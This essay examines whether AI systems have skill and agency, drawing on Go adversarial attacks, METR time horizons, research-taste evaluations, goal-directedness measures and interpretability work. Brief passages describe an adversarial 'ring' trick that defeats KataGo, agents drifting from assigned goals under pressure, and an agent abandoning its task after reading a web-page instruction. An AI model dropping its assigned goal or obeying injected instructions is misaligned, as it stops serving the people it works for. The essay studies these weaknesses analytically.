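In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat it. Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the stones. A human expert learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

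Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences against the attack: training on positions from it, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. The retrained programs had learned to avoid particular defeats but had not corrected the way they misjudged rings.

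It seems too harsh to conclude that KataGo was never skilled at Go, because the attacker could practise for as long as it liked against an opponent that never changed. No human champion has had to face that. If someone could play a million games against a copy of Lee Sedol that forgot each game, they might well find a trick that always worked. People also have blind spots, which conjurors exploit.

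Still, the weakness matters because the trick is easy for a person to understand. KataGo is extremely skilled in the kinds of positions that strong players reach, and much less skilled in others. Its record against ordinary opponents hides this because those other positions rarely come up. A claim that a machine has a skill should therefore specify the conditions in which it was tested, and these should include some that its training didn't cover.

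### Software tasks that take a person a day

Language models do a much wider range of work than Go programs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares models with people by the length of the tasks the models can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, however long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, then gave the same tasks to models.

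Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

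Horizons this long are hard to estimate precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier collection took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The human times are also uncertain because some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under any of the assumptions tested. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

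The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 minutes and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length.

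Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to mean much. They don't involve other agents, they seldom require economising on a scarce resource, few of them penalise mistakes, and their answers must be ones a computer can mark. METR's researchers listed these differences from real work themselves. These differences limit what the results show, but someone who can finish a day's programming without help is a skilled programmer even if they have never dealt with a difficult client.

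### The same agents in a real workplace

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for the company's agents on tasks that arise in its own research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures look much worse than METR's. The commentator Naam argues in a November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. But part of the gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. Naam notes that METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. An expert ten times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in a little under three hours, roughly the task length at which OpenAI's agents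 succeed half the time.

The gap is harder to explain away when agents must be reliable. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmarks suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Even a tenfold difference between experts and newcomers would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A plumber who could finish half of all three-hour jobs but could be trusted only with quarter-hour ones would be unusual. The comparison with benchmarks is slightly unfair because employees sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, though Naam tries to allow for this in his OpenAI figure.

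Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required writing code for the systems that run finished models. These tasks are all parts of one job, and a person who can write such code can normally learn to monitor a training run quite quickly. We tend to assume that human abilities go together in this way, but an agent's success at one task is weaker evidence that it can do related ones.

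### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

A researcher also has to decide what is worth trying. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. Models were given eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran it and reported back. This continued until the model had used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours had passed.

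Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared each model's efficiency with that of the best expert attempt. If the best expert needed 30 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 15, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, but the whole 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is above human level.

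How fast models are improving depends on the measure used. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The final score did not accelerate in this way, and its doubling time was 14.6 months. The two trends are compatible because a small gain in score can save a lot of computing if the last few points take the most computing to gain.

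Models do worse when they have to judge ideas before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

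METR found something similar. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here as well, and METR rates test designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline acceptable, whereas such work was clearly below standard a year earlier.

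This pattern probably has two explanations. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models have had more useful practice at coding than at choosing a direction for research. Tests of judgement such as *IdeaTaste* also use human opinion as the standard, so a model that proposed an excellent experiment nobody carried out in 2026 would get no credit for it. *TasteVal* instead scores choices by the results of the experiments, and the best model beat the experts. That makes it better evidence of skill, though it covers only a small part of a scientist's work.

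### Learning during a task, and afterwards

Skill usually includes the ability to handle new problems. *TasteVal* is fairly good evidence of this ability, because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new problems and have kept them private. A model couldn't have memorised the answers, so it had to apply what it had learned elsewhere. The test also requires learning within the task. For example, if the third experiment shows that a larger network doesn't help, a good researcher won't use the fourth to try an even larger one.

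This learning works differently from AlphaGo's. A released model's connections normally stay fixed, while the text it receives changes to include the results so far. The model can learn quickly during a task, but when the task ends and the text disappears, it has to start again.

Engineers can make the learning last by letting the system keep notes. Voyager's library of Minecraft code was an early example. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang and colleagues describe agents that write down which strategies worked, revise this "playbook" after further attempts, and read it before the next task. On tests of agents, this improved results by an average of 10.6% over strong alternatives, without changing the model.

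An AI agent that keeps notes on its own attempts could be described as practising or as just following better instructions. If it fails to log in to a website, finds out why and writes the reason down, its own attempt has improved its later performance, which is most of what people mean by learning from a mistake. Ryle's skilled mountaineer does the same without writing anything down. Notes are worse at storing things that are hard to put into words, such as how a sentence should sound, and the agent has to find the right note at the right time. Such an agent can reasonably be said to learn, but in a narrower way than a person does.

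### Results and mechanisms

Nearly all the evidence about language models so far concerns their results. Results are appropriate evidence of skill, at least if skill is mainly control across varied conditions. They are less satisfactory as evidence of agency, because a model could complete a day's work either by pursuing a goal or by producing, at each step, what usually comes next in such work.

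Wong argues in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that neither behaviour nor internal structure alone can settle whether a system is an agent. People who look only at behaviour count too many things as agents. Those who rely on structure alone start from a creature they already regard as an agent, usually a healthy adult human, and tend to exclude anything built differently. They need a reason to think that other structures can't support agency, and mostly they haven't given one. But Wong also holds that we would stop calling a system an agent if we found nothing inside it that could plausibly explain its agent-like behaviour.

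Wong separates two questions that philosophers often confuse: whether a system can act at all, and whether a particular piece of behaviour was an action. With people, normally only the second question arises, as when someone asks whether a kick was deliberate or a reflex. With a machine, one can easily distinguish an output that results from training from one caused by a faulty circuit, but this doesn't show that the trained output was an action.

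Conversation shows the weakness of behavioural evidence. In one experiment Wong cites, people judged the language model GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations and real people to be human in 67%. Wong still doubts that ChatGPT is an agent, despite how close these figures are. Wong suggests looking for reasoning and abstraction, which involve mental action in people, for instance with visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. This is a sensible way to look for agency in something without a body. But a puzzle score is also behavioural evidence, so it can't supply the structural half of Wong's proposal, which requires examining how the system works internally.

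### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

A low score can mean that a system lacks the ability to reach a goal or that it isn't using its ability to pursue it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They first tested models on the parts of a task, such as measuring blocks and planning how to stack them. From this they predicted how well each model would do on the whole task if it made full use of those abilities. In simplified form,

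goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score).

Suppose random moves produce a tower 10 cm high, and a model's abilities should allow 30 cm, but it builds one of 25 cm. The model has achieved 15 of the 20 cm it should be able to add over random moves, so its goal-directedness is 75%. A weaker model that should manage only 18 cm, and reaches it, would score 100%. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness, and that encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Each model's level was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a real property of the model.

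This still measures what Shea calls outcome-directedness in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026). A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour tends to bring about a certain result. It is goal-directed, in Shea's sense, if it has internal states that represent the goal and uses them to work out what to do. The formula can't be used to distinguish the two, because a system might build tall towers using a routine that contains no representation of height.

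#### Keeping a goal

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues had models trade in a simulated stock market. Each model was given a goal at the start and then pressured to pursue a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest version of the test, but all the models drifted from their goals to some extent.

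As the record of earlier steps grew longer, the models drifted by becoming more likely to continue its pattern, whatever goal they had been given. In people we would call that falling into a habit. Steady behaviour is therefore ambiguous, because an agent that buys the same kind of share for the hundredth time may be pursuing its goal or just copying the previous 99 purchases. Arike and colleagues could tell the difference only because they changed the circumstances. The models in this experiment are now old, and a newer one might keep to its goal for longer, but its steady behaviour would still be ambiguous.

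#### Planning ahead

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports evidence that a language model can plan, though some critics have inferred that such models can't because they produce text one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a pattern of activity that represents "rabbit" was already present, and the line ended with that word.

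When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they put in a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The early state therefore helped to determine the words in between, much as an intention to reach a place determines the turns on the way.

This is the kind of evidence about inner organisation that the functionalist argument for agency needs, because it identifies a state by its causes and effects. However, it concerns only a few words of verse. An agent that works for hours usually writes its plan down, so researchers can test the plan's effect more simply by editing it and seeing whether the later steps change to match.

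#### Wanting the same things consistently

Shea argues that an agent must represent goals, calculate how to reach them, and have enough unity of purpose that the goals don't keep defeating one another. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants her friends to think well of her. She can give more weight to either goal, but if she changes the weights every few minutes, she will probably achieve neither.

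A language-model agent might have to cut a company's computing costs while keeping its website fast. If it switches off a server at noon to save money, switches it on again at one because pages are loading slowly, and switches it off again at two when it sees the bill, each step is a competent way to achieve one of its goals. The agent would get full marks on a test that scored each step separately, but it would achieve neither goal over the day.

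According to Shea, accounts that define agency by patterns of behaviour already require some coherence, because an incoherent system shows no clear pattern. Accounts based on inner representations have to add coherence as a separate requirement. This requirement becomes more important as systems become more sophisticated. AlphaGo, for example, has only one goal, so it can't have conflicting goals. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and accepts that people are often quite incoherent, so one lapse wouldn't disqualify a machine from being an agent.

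Evidence on whether language models have stable preferences is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, for example, has preferences that form a cycle. Such cycles were rarer in larger models, and a single scale of value could account for most of those models' choices. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan and colleagues found that the cultural preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question. If listing the options differently changes a model's answer, the model may have no settled preference on that point.

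Both studies asked models what they preferred, and neither shows that the answers guide what an agent does when it has tools and a job to finish. A better experiment would give an agent two conflicting goals, let it work for several days, and record whether it trades them off at a steady rate. In the server case, researchers could calculate from the agent's decisions how many pounds it would spend to save a second of loading time. If the figure stayed about the same when they reworded the task, that would be good evidence of the unity Shea has in mind.

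### Is the agent only a character?

Another objection is that the behaviour looks purposeful but the purposes don't belong to the model. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. Its training text contains many characters, and the prompt affects which kind it plays. On this view, when it says it wants to help, it is continuing the dialogue as a helpful assistant would.

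They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can say that it has thought of something and answer just as smoothly. But if it reveals the object at the end and then generates that reply again from the same point, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. It seems never to have chosen one. Similarly, a model that says it has a goal may only be keeping open every character who would have said what it has said so far.

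The objection that a language model is only playing a role is strong against taking the model's word for what it wants, but weaker when the model acts. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't kill anybody, because the poison is fake and the actor has purposes of his own, such as earning a living. If a language-model agent "plays" an assistant who deletes old files, the files are actually deleted. The model may also have no purposes apart from those of the role. Being trained to predict text doesn't make that its real purpose, because a trained system needn't want what its training rewarded.

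A functionalist can add that calling something a character doesn't show that its goals are unreal. On this view, a goal is real if some state functions as one, by persisting, combining with information and changing the behaviour when the information changes. The rhyme experiment found a state that did some of this, regardless of whose plan it was. In twenty questions there was perhaps no such state for the object, in which case the sceptic is right about that example. Letting the model write the object in a private file before the first question fixes this, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

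The remaining part of the objection concerns stability. A few lines of text may be enough to replace one character with another that has opposite aims, and people don't change so easily. Researchers can test whether this happens to a given agent, as Arike and colleagues did. An agent that dropped its task whenever it read an instruction to do so on a web page would have very little unity of purpose. If it kept to the task through a week of distractions, its scripted manner would hardly count against that unity.

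### Model, memory and tools

The private file raises the question of what the agent is. The model alone is a long list of numbers, which does nothing until a computer runs it. In a chat, it produces text. With a browser, a set of notes and a program that keeps calling it until the work is finished, it can book a hall or repair software. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, without requiring mental states like a person's. It distinguishes a language model that only chats from one that can use tools, which seems right because tools change what a system can do.

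Some philosophers will reply that tools can't turn something into an agent, since a carpenter is no more of an agent with a hammer than without one. But a carpenter without a hammer still has plans, while a model without its notes may have none that last beyond the current text. The notes are more like the notebook in a 1998 example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down the address of a museum and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Anyone who finds this too generous can say that Otto uses the notebook as a tool, but that is harder to say about a model whose goal is stored in its notes.

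Changing a system's parts one at a time can show what each contributes. *TasteVal* did this for skill. It paired every model with the same coding agent, so differences in the results must have come from the model that chose the experiments. The same method would work for goals. If an agent abandons its project when someone deletes its notes, the goal was stored in the notes. If it continues the project after engineers replace the model, the goal, at least, didn't belong to the original model.

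Suppose a landlord and a tenant each use an AI system to negotiate the rent, and both systems run on the same model. One tries to raise the rent and the other to lower it. If the model were the agent, it would be working against itself and would badly fail Shea's test. The two systems don't have this problem, because each has its own instructions, conversation record and aim, and may pursue that aim consistently throughout the negotiation. They are therefore better candidates for agency than the model they share, though their skill at bargaining comes mostly from that model.
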